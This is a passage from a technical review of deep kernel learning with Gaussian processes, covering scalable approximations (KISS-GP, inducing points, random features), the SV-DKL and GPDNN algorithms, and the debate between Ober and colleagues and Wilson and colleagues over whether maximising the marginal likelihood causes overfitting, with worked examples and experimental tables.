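The grid's weakness is that it grows too quickly with dimension, since 100 points per dimension means ten billion points in five dimensions. So in 2015 Wilson and colleagues had their networks reduce every input to two features. Networks ending in 50 features had performed about as well, but the fast algebra works best with five or fewer. With two features, the GP added only about 10% to the network's running time.

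*The Price of Linear Time* (Moreno, Xiao and Mei, 2025) gave the first general error analysis. With cubic interpolation on a grid of $m$ points in $d$ dimensions, the error in each kernel value shrinks as $m^{-3/d}$, but the error of the whole matrix also grows with the number of training points, $n$. The grid must therefore grow as $n^{d/3}$ to guarantee a fixed matrix error. Ignoring constants, a million training points require 10,000 grid points in two dimensions, a million in three and ten billion in five. The analysis thus guarantees linear time with a fixed error only up to three dimensions. These are upper bounds, so actual errors may be much smaller.

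KISS-GP slightly understates the variance between grid points. If the grid spacing equals one length-scale, an RBF kernel with variance 1 has an interpolated prior variance of 0.92 halfway between two points. At half that spacing, the value is 0.99. This matters in DKL because training can shorten the length-scale or spread out the features, so a grid that was fine enough at first can become too coarse. The bound that Moreno and colleagues derive for the predictive covariance is also weaker than the one for the kernel. The covariance bound shrinks as the grid becomes finer in one or two dimensions, but not in three or more.

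### Variational inducing points and the ELBO

Inducing points are a small set of learned pseudo-inputs that stand in for the full dataset. Hensman, Matthews and Ghahramani (2014), in *Scalable Variational Gaussian Process Classification*, used them to handle both large datasets and class labels. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the function's values at $m$ inducing points. Their method approximates the distribution of $\mathbf{u}$ given the data by a Gaussian $q(\mathbf{u})$ with learned mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and covariance $S$. Combining $q(\mathbf{u})$ with the GP's conditional distribution given $\mathbf{u}$ yields a distribution $q(f_i)$ for the function's value at each training input.

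Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which can never exceed the log marginal likelihood:

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid\theta) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{q(f_i)}\big[\log p(y_i\mid f_i)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\mathbf{u})\,\Vert\,p(\mathbf{u})\big).$$

The first term measures how well the approximate function predicts the training targets, averaged over the function's remaining uncertainty. For two classes, each expectation is an integral over one variable, which a computer can approximate accurately with a few function evaluations. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q(\mathbf{u})$ is from the GP prior $p(\mathbf{u})$. It has a closed form because both distributions are Gaussian.

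The smallest case has one input with label $+1$, prior variance 1 and an inducing point at the input. By symmetry the marginal likelihood is exactly 0.5, so its logarithm is −0.693. With mean 0.56 and variance 0.68, $q$ gives an expected log-likelihood of −0.503 and a divergence of 0.192, so the ELBO is −0.695. The gap of 0.002 arises because the true posterior is slightly skewed, while $q$ is symmetric.

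The first term is a sum over examples, like an ordinary network's loss. A training step can therefore use a random minibatch of $B$ examples and multiply the sum of their terms by $n/B$, which gives the right gradient on average. Ober and colleagues found that the noise from this sampling also helps reduce overfitting. Each step takes on the order of $Bm^2 + m^3$ operations, plus those of the network itself, regardless of the dataset's size.

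In DKL the inducing points usually lie in feature space. Each one is a feature vector that the base kernel compares directly with the network's output, and it need not correspond to any real photograph. Training updates the inducing points, $\boldsymbol\mu$, $S$, the kernel parameters and the network weights jointly.

For a new input with features $\mathbf{z}_*$, let $\mathbf{k}_*$ now hold its kernel values with the inducing points. The approximate variance is

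$$k(\mathbf{z}_*,\mathbf{z}_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mathbf{k}_* + \mathbf{k}_*^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1} S\, K_{ZZ}^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

The first two terms give the variance that would remain if the function were known exactly at every inducing point. The third adds the uncertainty about those values. With an RBF kernel, $\mathbf{k}_*$ goes to zero far from all the inducing points, so the variance returns to its prior value, as in the exact GP. The mean returns to zero, which in two-class problems gives each class a probability of one half.

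Too few inducing points make this variance too large near the data. With a single inducing point and a prior variance of 1, an input one length-scale away keeps a variance of at least 0.63, even with thousands of training examples at that input. In regression, the ELBO contains a penalty equal to the total prior variance that the inducing points leave unexplained at the training inputs, divided by $2\sigma_n^2$. Training can reduce this penalty by moving inducing points towards the data or by raising the noise variance. Raising the noise variance shifts some of the reported uncertainty from epistemic to aleatoric.

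### Random Fourier features and their shrinking variance

Rahimi and Recht's random Fourier features replace the GP with a finite linear model. Drawing $M$ random frequencies $\boldsymbol\omega_j$ from a stationary kernel's spectral density and $M$ random phases $b_j$ gives the features

$$\phi_j(\mathbf{z}) = \sqrt{2/M}\,\cos(\boldsymbol\omega_j^\top\mathbf{z} + b_j),$$

whose inner product $\boldsymbol\phi(\mathbf{z})^\top\boldsymbol\phi(\mathbf{z}')$ approximates the kernel, here with signal variance 1. What remains is Bayesian linear regression, as with a linear base kernel, and its cost is again linear in $n$. For class labels, users typically add a Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution of the weights with a Gaussian centred on its peak.

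van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, compared this approach with inducing points on a one-dimensional regression problem. The training data left a gap between −3 and 3. One model, SNGP, used random features and the other, DUE, used 20 inducing points. Both placed them on similar networks constrained to preserve distances, with all other settings shared.

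| Training points | Random features, inside the gap | Inducing points, inside the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | wide interval | wide interval |
| 1,000,000 | as narrow as where there are data | about as wide as before |

The 999,000 extra points all lay outside the gap and gave almost no information about the function inside it, yet the random-feature model's uncertainty there fell to nearly zero. The comparison is a single plotted example from a paper that proposes the inducing-point model, but the mathematics predicts the same result.

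As with a linear base kernel, the model has only $M$ weights to learn from the data. Each cosine extends over the whole space, and no combination of different cosines is zero throughout a region. Data that fill any one region therefore provide some information about every weight, and so about the function inside the gap.

The eigenvalues of $\Phi^\top\Phi/n$, where the rows of $\Phi$ are the training inputs' random features, show how quickly this happens. If the prior variance of each weight is 1, the variance left along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is

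$$\frac{1}{1 + n\lambda/\sigma_n^2}.$$

Suppose the combination of weights that matters most inside the gap has $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, because it barely affects the function where the data lie, and the noise variance is 0.01. The remaining variance is 0.91 with 1,000 points and 0.01 with a million. Using more random features introduces directions with smaller eigenvalues, so the collapse takes more data but still happens. An exact RBF kernel avoids it because it has infinitely many directions, with eigenvalues that approach zero.

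An inducing-point model also learns a finite number of values, but the second term of its variance formula depends only on where the inducing points lie, so data elsewhere cannot reduce the variance in the gap below that term. KISS-GP also avoids the problem, because each of its grid values affects the function only nearby. Distant data therefore leave the grid values inside a wide gap almost undetermined.

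### Two algorithms for deep kernels with class labels

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning*, combined the KISS-GP grid with the ELBO. Their algorithm, SV-DKL, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier with a softmax output, which turns a list of scores into class probabilities. The network ends in one feature per class.
2. Put a separate GP with an RBF kernel on each feature. Each GP has a one-dimensional input, so its inducing points can sit on a short grid.
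3. Mix the GPs' outputs with a square matrix, initially the identity, and pass the result through a softmax.
4. For each minibatch, draw one random sample of the inducing values from $q(\mathbf{u})$, interpolate to get the function values, and estimate the ELBO.
5. Update everything together, including the network weights and the mixing matrix.

Interpolation makes the function an exact weighted sum of the inducing values, $\mathbf{f} = A\mathbf{u}$. The variance of $\mathbf{f}$ given $\mathbf{u}$ is therefore zero, and all the model's uncertainty about the function comes from $q(\mathbf{u})$.

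In *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness in Gaussian Process Hybrid Deep Networks*, Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) let the inducing points move anywhere in feature space instead of fixing them to a grid. This takes more computation per inducing point, so their model, GPDNN, uses fewer of them. GPDNN has one GP per class, and each GP receives the whole feature vector. It replaces the softmax with a robustmax, which gives probability $1-\beta$ to the class with the largest function value and splits $\beta$ equally among the others.

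| | SV-DKL | GPDNN on CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Inducing points | on a fixed grid for each feature | 80, freely placed |
| Features | one per class | 25 |
| Input to each GP | one feature | all features |
| Pretraining | ordinary softmax training | 225 or 300 epochs with a softmax |
| Batch size | 5,000 images or 50,000 flights | 64 |

The GPDNN column describes a 40-layer network, which failed to train from a random start with a GP output. Smaller networks, with 50 or 100 features and 100 inducing points, did not need pretraining.

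The input to each GP affects the error bars. Suppose the training images have feature pairs near (0, 0) and (5, 5), in units of the length-scale, and a new image has features (0, 5). Each of SV-DKL's two GPs takes one feature, and both values are close to training values, so both GPs give low variance. GPDNN uses the whole pair, which is about five length-scales from the nearest training image, so it gives almost the full prior variance. SV-DKL therefore depends more on the network to give unfamiliar inputs individual feature values far from those in the training data.

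SV-DKL's accuracy gains were small but consistent. On 5.9 million flight records, it predicted delays with 78.1% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for the plain network and 77.5% for a GP fitted to the network's frozen features. Training took four hours instead of half an hour, although part of SV-DKL ran on a slower processor. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.0%, while the average negative log probability of the correct label barely changed (0.738 to 0.734).

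The quality of GPDNN's probabilities depended heavily on $\beta$, a single number in the likelihood that is the same for every input. For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, fixing $\beta$ at 0.001 gave an average log likelihood of −1.61, worse than the plain network's −1.24, because the model was confident about many of its mistakes. When Bradshaw and colleagues learned $\beta$ from the data, it rose to about 0.04 and the log likelihood improved to −1.09, better than the plain network's. The error rate hardly changed.

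### Software and practice since

Training has become simpler since these two algorithms appeared. van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a GP with inducing points directly on 640 features, from scratch, using the optimiser settings of an ordinary network. They first passed 1,000 training images through the untrained network, placed the inducing points at the cluster centres of the resulting features, and set the length-scale to the average distance between features. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy was 95.6% with ten inducing points and 95.5% with 1,000, so ten were enough to classify familiar images. An epoch took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for the plain network. These results do not test the error bars on unfamiliar images.

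They used GPyTorch, whose tutorials include a version of SV-DKL with 64 grid points per feature between −10 and 10. GPyTorch remains a standard choice. Moreno and colleagues cite it in 2025 as high-quality software for KISS-GP, with 3,500 stars on GitHub, and the 2026 economics and finance text mentioned earlier uses it to teach DKL. For features with too many dimensions for a regular grid, Moreno and colleagues point to newer versions of KISS-GP that interpolate on sparse grids or on a permutohedral lattice, which needs far fewer neighbours per point. Their error bounds cover only the original regular grid.

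## Whether the marginal likelihood prevents overfitting

A network with more weights than training points can usually fit every target, noise included. People who train ordinary networks guard against this with a validation set, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or early stopping. In 2015 Wilson and colleagues argued that DKL needs neither regularisation nor cross-validation because, although the model's capacity grows with the data, "its complexity is automatically calibrated through the marginal likelihood". They took this reasoning from ordinary kernels, where the marginal likelihood's complexity term penalises short length-scales and its data-fit term penalises long ones.

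Their own experiments did not test the claim cleanly, because the marginal likelihood only adjusted pretrained weights that already worked. Ober and colleagues tested it directly in 2021 and concluded that the claim does not hold for kernels with very many parameters. They found that raising the marginal likelihood of a deep kernel can cause worse overfitting than training a plain network. In September 2025 the four original authors published a reply that deals mainly with the mathematics behind that conclusion and much less with the experiments.

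### The data-fit term at the optimum

Most kernels have an adjustable signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ that multiplies everything else. If the noise variance is adjustable too, one can write it as a multiple of the signal variance, $\sigma_n^2 = \hat\sigma_n^2\sigma_f^2$. The covariance matrix of the targets then factors as

$$C = K + \sigma_n^2 I = \sigma_f^2\,\hat C, \qquad \hat C = \hat K + \hat\sigma_n^2 I,$$

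where $\hat K$ holds the correlations between function values. Apart from a constant, the log marginal likelihood is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{n}{2}\log\sigma_f^2 \;-\; \frac12\log\lvert\hat C\rvert \;-\; \frac{1}{2\sigma_f^2}\,\mathbf{y}^\top\hat C^{-1}\mathbf{y}.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\sigma_f^2$ to zero gives the best signal variance,

$$\sigma_f^2 = \frac1n\,\mathbf{y}^\top\hat C^{-1}\mathbf{y}.$$

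Substituting this value into the last term of $\mathcal{L}$, the data-fit term, cancels the targets. The term therefore equals $-n/2$ at the optimum for any kernel and any data, which is Proposition 1 of Ober and colleagues. In their experiment with 200 points, it settled near −100 in each of five training runs.

After training, then, two kernels can differ in marginal likelihood only through the complexity term,

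$$\frac12\log\lvert C\rvert = \frac n2\log\sigma_f^2 + \frac12\log\lvert\hat C\rvert.$$

Ober and colleagues argued that training has little room to shrink $\sigma_f^2$, since a smaller value would spoil the fit, so most of the improvement has to come from lowering the determinant $\lvert\hat C\rvert$. Without noise, this determinant is 1 when all the points are uncorrelated and 0 when any two are perfectly correlated. Training should therefore raise the correlations between all the points, even unrelated ones. An ordinary kernel has only a handful of parameters, which limits how much training can raise the correlations. A network's weights, they argued, give training enough freedom to raise them with little damage to the fit.

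*Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) adapted the argument to GPs with inducing points, and *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) warned that a deep-kernel GP can overfit even when its complexity term is reassuringly low.

### The data fit comes back through the signal variance

Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, objected that the argument would apply to almost any kernel. A very long length-scale makes the determinant of an RBF kernel's matrix arbitrarily small. If the determinant decided the outcome, ordinary GP fits would be almost straight lines, which they aren't.

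They traced the error to the signal variance. Its best value is not a constant, because it depends on the targets and on all the other parameters $\theta$, including the network's weights. Substituting it into the complexity term gives the full quantity that training minimises:

$$J(\theta) = \frac n2\log\!\left(\frac1n\,\mathbf{y}^\top\hat C_\theta^{-1}\mathbf{y}\right) + \frac12\log\lvert\hat C_\theta\rvert.$$

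The first logarithm still contains the targets. A kernel that makes the observed targets unlikely needs a large signal variance to explain them, which increases the first term. Proposition 1 is correct, but the data fit has only moved from one term to another.

This shows that the reply is right about the algebra. That conclusion is a little unfair to Ober and colleagues, who derived the formula for the best signal variance and said that the need to fit the data limits this variance. But they did not substitute the formula into the complexity term. The formula does not show how well its first term restrains a kernel that contains a network.

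### What two points show

The smallest useful case has two training points, no noise, and a correlation $r$ between the two function values. Then $\lvert\hat C\rvert = 1-r^2$ and

$$\mathbf{y}^\top\hat C^{-1}\mathbf{y} = \frac{y_1^2+y_2^2-2r\,y_1y_2}{1-r^2}.$$

For targets 1 and 0.5 the objective becomes

$$J(r) = \log\frac{1.25-r}{2} - \frac12\log(1-r^2).$$

Its derivative is zero where $r(1.25-r) = 1-r^2$, which gives $r = 0.8$. The table compares this case with equal and opposite targets, and with the determinant term on its own. Lower values are better.

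| Correlation $r$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant term alone, any targets | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.51 | −1.16 | −1.96 |
| Full objective, targets 1 and 1 | 0.00 | −0.55 | −1.10 | −1.83 | −2.65 |
| Full objective, targets 1 and 0.5 | −0.47 | −0.84 | −0.98 | −0.73 | −0.08 |
| Full objective, targets 1 and −1 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.83 | 2.65 |

The determinant term falls as the correlation rises, whatever the targets, but the full objective does so only when the targets are equal. With targets 1 and 0.5, raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.99 increases the best signal variance from 0.6 to 6.5, because strongly correlated values rarely differ by that much unless the variance is large. The larger variance raises the objective by more than the determinant term lowers it. With opposite targets, the best correlation is the lowest that the kernel allows, which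 is zero for an RBF kernel. The reply is therefore right that the data fit limits correlation.

The row for equal targets is an instance of a general theorem. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (Karvonen and Oates, 2022) proves it for noise-free data and a class of kernels that includes the Matérn family, which are rougher than the RBF kernel. If every target differs from the prior mean by the same constant, the best length-scale is infinite, and the model then predicts that constant difference everywhere with zero variance. This can happen with only two observations. Neither fitting the signal variance as well nor replacing the marginal likelihood with leave-one-out cross-validation prevents it. If the targets are not constant and the signal variance is fixed, the best length-scale is finite.

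An ordinary kernel can have this problem when the whole dataset follows a very simple pattern, such as a constant value. A deep kernel can also have it within separate groups of data, because training can move all the inputs with targets near 1 to one place in feature space and all those with targets near −1 to another.

### Why a network can escape the restraint

The problem can be worse with more than two points, because unequal targets may no longer keep the correlations low. In another noise-free example, inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 have targets 0.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −0.5. An RBF kernel on the inputs has to keep the points in that order. A small network can instead map them to equally spaced features sorted by target, in the order 2, 4, 1, 3. The table gives $J$ for both arrangements at several spacings.

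| Correlation between neighbours | RBF kernel on the inputs | RBF kernel on the sorted features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.61 | 3.55 | −0.37 |
| 0.88 | 7.94 | −1.31 |
| 0.98 | 13.69 | −2.96 |

For the kernel on the inputs, any substantial correlation raises $J$, so the best choice is to treat the points as unrelated, which is sensible for four numbers with no visible pattern. On the sorted features, the targets lie on a straight line, so a very smooth function fits them. The best signal variance still rises, from 1.25 to 16, but the determinant shrinks faster, so $J$ keeps falling as every correlation approaches 1.

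The resulting error bars are far too narrow. If the network's output changes linearly between inputs 2 and 3 and the neighbour correlation is 0.98, the model predicts 0 at input 2.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.001, even though the targets on either side are −1.5 and 1.5. A noise term would stop $J$ from falling indefinitely only if something also kept the fitted noise variance from shrinking.

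The example uses the full objective from the reply, including the data-fit term. The objection about RBF length-scales holds here when the kernel acts directly on the inputs, but a flexible network can still produce the over-correlation that Ober and colleagues described. Whether training produces it in practice depends on the network, the starting weights and the optimiser, and can only be determined by experiment.

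The same loophole appears when the log marginal likelihood is written as a sum of log predictive probabilities, each for a point not yet used. Training chooses the weights after seeing all the targets, so each prediction already depends on the target it is meant to predict. Hardly any information leaks this way with three kernel parameters, but with thousands of weights the features can encode the targets. For the same reason, scoring held-out predictions during training doesn't fix the problem. *Guided Deep Kernel Learning* (Achituve, Chechik and Fetaya, 2023) trained deep kernels to predict one part of the training data from the rest, and this objective also led to overconfidence on three small regression datasets.

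### Two hundred points and 5,000 weights

Ober and colleagues began with a standard one-dimensional regression problem of 200 points. Their network had hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and two output features, with about 5,350 parameters. They used an RBF base kernel and trained the model with exact DKL for 10,000 steps, using all the data at every step. For comparison, they fitted an ordinary GP with an RBF kernel and trained a plain network of the same depth on squared error, for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate.

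The ordinary GP gave a smooth curve, while the DKL curve was jagged and shot off outside the range of the data. The plain network overfitted a little, but less than DKL. As the over-correlation argument predicts, the fitted DKL kernel gave a correlation close to 1 across the whole input range, whereas in the ordinary GP the correlation with a given point fell away on both sides of it.

DKL training was also unstable. The marginal likelihood repeatedly spiked, and different random starts ended at different values with visibly different fits. A learning rate ten times smaller helped only slightly. Of two DKL fits, the one with stronger correlations had the higher marginal likelihood. Removing part of the data strengthened the correlations further and made the overfitting substantially worse. Achituve and colleagues likewise consider the problem most severe when data are limited, though they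 add that DKL can be overconfident on large datasets too.

These comparisons are based on plotted curves rather than test scores. They also use a problem where an ordinary kernel already fitted the data well, so there was nothing for DKL to improve.

### Better marginal likelihood, worse predictions

For real data, Ober and colleagues used five UCI regression datasets, each with 20 random splits into 90% training and 10% test data. They trained DKL with both full batches and minibatches. Full-batch training used all the training data at every step, with exact inference on the two small datasets (Boston and Energy) and 1,000 inducing points on the others. Minibatch training used inducing points on all five datasets and random batches of 32 or 100 examples. They applied a small weight decay to all the networks.

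The table gives the training objective (the log marginal likelihood or the ELBO) and the test log likelihood, both per data point. Higher is better in every column.

| Dataset | Objective, full-batch DKL | Objective, minibatch DKL | Test, full-batch DKL | Test, minibatch DKL | Test, full-batch network | Test, ordinary GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.47 | 0.47 | −67.55 | −1.12 | −132.41 | −0.33 |
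| Energy | 3.01 | 1.21 | −2.63 | 1.22 | −0.04 | 0.15 |
| Power | 0.57 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Protein | −0.32 | −0.35 | −1.86 | −1.29 | −1.09 | −1.00 |
| Kin40k | 1.41 | 2.62 | 1.33 | 1.73 | 1.17 | 0.33 |

On the first four datasets, full-batch training reached the better objective but the worse test result. If the marginal likelihood measured how well a deep kernel generalises, the better objective would have come with the better test result. The clearest cases are Boston, Energy and Power, because the two objectives are nearly equal on Protein.

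Overfitting harms DKL's error bars more than its accuracy. On Boston, full-batch DKL fitted the training targets almost exactly and had a test RMSE of 0.41 (in standard deviations of the target), modestly worse than the 0.35 with minibatches. But with errors of that size, its test log likelihood of −67.55 corresponds to a predicted standard deviation of about 0.035, roughly twelve times too small. The near-perfect training fit had led to a very low estimate of the noise.

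The claim that DKL can overfit worse than a plain network has more mixed support. Full-batch DKL had a lower test log likelihood than the full-batch network on Energy, Power and Protein, but a higher one on Boston and Kin40k. The two models' test RMSEs were close on all five datasets. An ordinary GP with a few kernel parameters had a higher test log likelihood than every deep model on Boston and Protein.

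Kin40k is the exception to the pattern, as minibatch training did better than full-batch training on both the objective and the test data. Ober and colleagues attribute this to an easy dataset with little noise. Another possible reason is that full-batch training ended too early. They stopped it after 8,000 steps to save computation, whereas minibatch training ran for 57,600 steps (160 passes through the 36,000 training points in batches of 100). Full-batch DKL also had the larger training error on Kin40k, as one would expect if it had not finished training.

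### Batch size on images

The image experiments varied the batch size and kept the number of training steps fixed. One task was to predict a person's age from a UTKFace photograph, using 20,000 training images, and the other was to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Both used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, with ten features and 1,000 inducing points.

Ober and colleagues first trained the network normally, then fitted a GP to its frozen features, then trained the network and GP jointly on the ELBO. They also trained the plain network for longer, so that extra training could not explain any gain for DKL. The table shows the average test log likelihood over three runs when the batch size increases from 100 to 200 (UTKFace) or from 100 to 500 (CIFAR-10). "Augmented" means that training also used randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images.

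| Data | Plain network | GP on frozen features | Network and GP trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | −53.72 → −48.48 | −7.55 → −5.36 | −4.74 → −10.43 |
| UTKFace, augmented | −1.22 → −2.72 | −0.92 → −0.63 | −0.76 → −1.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | −2.30 → −2.88 | −1.14 → −1.07 | −1.13 → −1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | −0.90 → −1.38 | −0.68 → −0.67 | −0.64 → −0.84 |

On UTKFace without augmentation, doubling the batch size raised the jointly trained model's ELBO from 1.03 to 1.43 and also raised its training log likelihood, but its test log likelihood fell from −4.74 to −10.43. The typical error in the predicted age improved from 0.38 to 0.34 standard deviations, so the drop in test log likelihood again came from the error bars.

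The fall in test log likelihood is not conclusive on its own, because it comes from three runs with standard errors of 1.35 and 2.94. The augmented version gives stronger evidence. Its ELBO rose from 0.14 to 0.45 while its test log likelihood fell from −0.76 to −1.55, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.17.

Comparing the columns for the frozen and jointly trained networks isolates the marginal likelihood's effect on the features. Joint training gave a better average than the frozen network in all four comparisons at the small batch size, though sometimes only slightly, and a worse average in all four at the larger batch size. Training the weights on the ELBO therefore helped when the gradients were noisy and hurt when they were less noisy. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, test accuracy stayed at 78% or 79% throughout, so the batch size affected the predicted probabilities but not the choice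 of class.

Ober and colleagues concluded that DKL succeeds in practice because of minibatches rather than a better marginal likelihood. Researchers already knew that noise from random batches helps ordinary networks generalise. Ober and colleagues thought this effect was stronger for DKL, but their results only partly support that. On Energy, Power and Protein, switching to minibatches helped DKL more than it helped the plain network. But in three of the four image comparisons, the plain network also got worse with larger batches, and on CIFAR-10 it lost more than DKL did. Larger batches at a fixed number of steps also mean more passes through the data, and the experiments do not separate the effect of those extra passes from that of the change in noise.

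If a deep kernel relies on minibatches to prevent overfitting, the batch size becomes another setting to tune. Tuning it requires a validation set, which the marginal likelihood was supposed to make unnecessary.

The same pattern appeared in a small classification test on 5,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Ober and colleagues used full batches and started every model from the same pretrained network. Joint training reached a low loss but overfitted significantly. A GP on the frozen network had the highest final loss of the three models but the best test accuracy, by a small margin. Proposition 1 does not cover class labels, but the ELBO contains a similar log determinant for the inducing points. Because the digits are easy to separate, the fit is soon nearly perfect, and training can still lower the loss after that by raising the correlations.

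Pretraining also mattered. The CIFAR-10 model reached 63% accuracy when trained from scratch, compared with 79% for the plain network. With 50 features instead of ten, its accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing. This is a failure of optimisation rather than overfitting, and it is avoidable. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a similar model from scratch on 640 features in the same year.

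### Successes that the reply points to

Wilson and colleagues do not re-examine these experiments in their reply. They respond that DKL works well in many applications, from designing biological sequences to predicting poverty from satellite images. They also say that minibatches are often unnecessary, because full-batch DKL regularly performs well in regression and classification, even with small datasets that grow as new results come in. As an example, they cite a 2024 study of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a model's predictions and error bars to choose the next experiment.

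These successes show that full-batch training does not always fail, but they don't show how often it does, and the reply gives no figures to compare with the UCI results. Some of the successes also have little bearing on the 2015 claim, because the authors count pretraining a network and then freezing it as a form of DKL, and in that form the marginal likelihood is not used to train the weights. In the image experiments, this form was also the safer choice with large batches.

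They also argue that having many parameters can't by itself cause overfitting, because variational autoencoders, networks that learn to generate data such as images, train millions of weights on a lower bound to the marginal likelihood. The comparison is loose, because an autoencoder's objective is a sum over thousands of independent images, each with its own hidden variables, and every image is a new test of the shared weights. A DKL regression has a single function, and all its targets together are one draw from the GP. The autoencoder is closer to the many-task version of DKL, where each task has its own function.

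The reply also mentions weight decay, averaging over the weights, and a conditional form of the marginal likelihood as safeguards. Weight decay needs the least computation, but the UCI networks already had it and still overfitted. Ober later gave a reason in his thesis. Weight decay shrinks the weights and therefore the features, but the GP's length-scales can shrink to match, which leaves the correlations unchanged.

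The two sides now disagree less on the general question than the titles of their papers suggest. Wilson and colleagues still hold that the marginal likelihood calibrates complexity, but they grant that it "can of course be misaligned with generalization" and that a model with many parameters needs care in training. This is weaker than their position in 2015, when they presented regularisation and cross-validation as unnecessary. Users of the method seem to agree that it needs care. *Deep Kernel Learning for Stratifying Glaucoma Trajectories* (2026) treats overfitting as a known risk of DKL's extra parameters and names minibatches and additional regularisation as the remedies.

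## Averaging over network weights and other changes to training

Standard DKL treats every network weight as a kernel parameter and fixes it at one value, the one that maximises the marginal likelihood. The alternative is to give the weights a prior and average over them. Bayes' rule then gives the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the base kernel's parameters $\theta$ a posterior distribution,

$$p(\mathbf{w},\theta\mid\mathbf{y}) \;\propto\; p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{w},\theta)\;p(\mathbf{w},\theta),$$

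whose first factor is the same marginal likelihood that ordinary training maximises. Each setting of the weights defines its own deep kernel and its own prediction $\bar f_*$, and the final prediction averages them all. Its variance has two parts:

$$\mathbb{V}[f_*] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w},\theta}\big[\mathbb{V}[f_*\mid\mathbf{w},\theta]\big] + \mathbb{V}_{\mathbf{w},\theta}\big[\bar f_*(\mathbf{w},\theta)\big].$$

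The first part is the average of the usual GP variances. The second is the variance of the predicted means across kernels, which standard DKL leaves out. In the earlier example with one training point, one set of weights put the test input at distance 2 from that point in feature space (mean 0.12, variance 0.98), and another put it at distance 0.1 (mean 0.90, variance 0.10). If the two sets are equally probable, the averaged prediction has mean 0.51 and variance 0.69, of which 0.15 comes from the difference between the two means.

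Averaging also makes overfitting harder. Maximisation finds the highest peak of the marginal likelihood, however narrow, whereas a peak's contribution to an average is proportional to its height times the prior probability of the region it covers. For example, weights that sort the training points by their targets might have a marginal likelihood $e^{20}$ times higher than ordinary weights, but they would contribute almost nothing if the ordinary weights filled a region $e^{30}$ times more probable under the prior.

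### Sampling the weights

The average has no closed form, so in practice one draws samples from the posterior and averages their predictions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws these samples by simulating a ball that rolls over a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. Each iteration gives the ball a random push, uses the gradient to follow it in small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation error.

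Ober and colleagues ran HMC on the 200-point regression problem where DKL had given a jagged curve. They discarded the first 10,000 iterations and kept every tenth of the next 1,000. With 20 steps per iteration, this took about 220,000 gradient evaluations, compared with 10,000 for ordinary DKL training. The overfitting disappeared and did not return when they removed part of the data. Outside the range of the data, the error bars were even wider than those of an ordinary GP. The results are plots without test scores, so they show that the curve is no longer jagged but not whether the wider error bars are the right size.

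HMC needs the gradient over the whole dataset at every step, which is too slow for large image collections. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) works with minibatches instead. It takes an ordinary gradient step and adds random noise:

$$\mathbf{w}_{t+1} = \mathbf{w}_t + \frac{\epsilon_t}{2}\,\hat{\mathbf{g}}_t + \sqrt{\epsilon_t}\,\boldsymbol\xi_t,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{g}}_t$ is a minibatch estimate of the gradient of the log posterior, $\epsilon_t$ is the step size and $\boldsymbol\xi_t$ is standard Gaussian noise. With $\epsilon_t = 10^{-4}$, the gradient has a multiplier of 0.00005 and the added noise a multiplier of 0.01. As the steps shrink, the added noise therefore outweighs the accidental noise from the minibatches, and the weights wander through the posterior instead of settling at a peak. SGLD usually omits the accept-or-reject step, so its samples are less exact than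 HMC's.

For the face and CIFAR-10 experiments, Ober and colleagues started SGLD from trained networks, ran it for 100 epochs, and then saved the weights every second epoch for another 100 epochs, which gave 50 samples. For DKL they used the ELBO instead of the marginal likelihood. The table compares the sampled models with models trained in the usual way, all with batches of 100 and no augmentation. "DKL, trained" is the version with a pretrained network and joint training.

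| | Plain network, trained | Plain network, sampled | DKL, trained | DKL, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, test RMSE | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| UTKFace, test log likelihood | −48.73 | 0.39 | −4.74 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, test accuracy | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, test log likelihood | −2.05 | −1.89 | −1.13 | −1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

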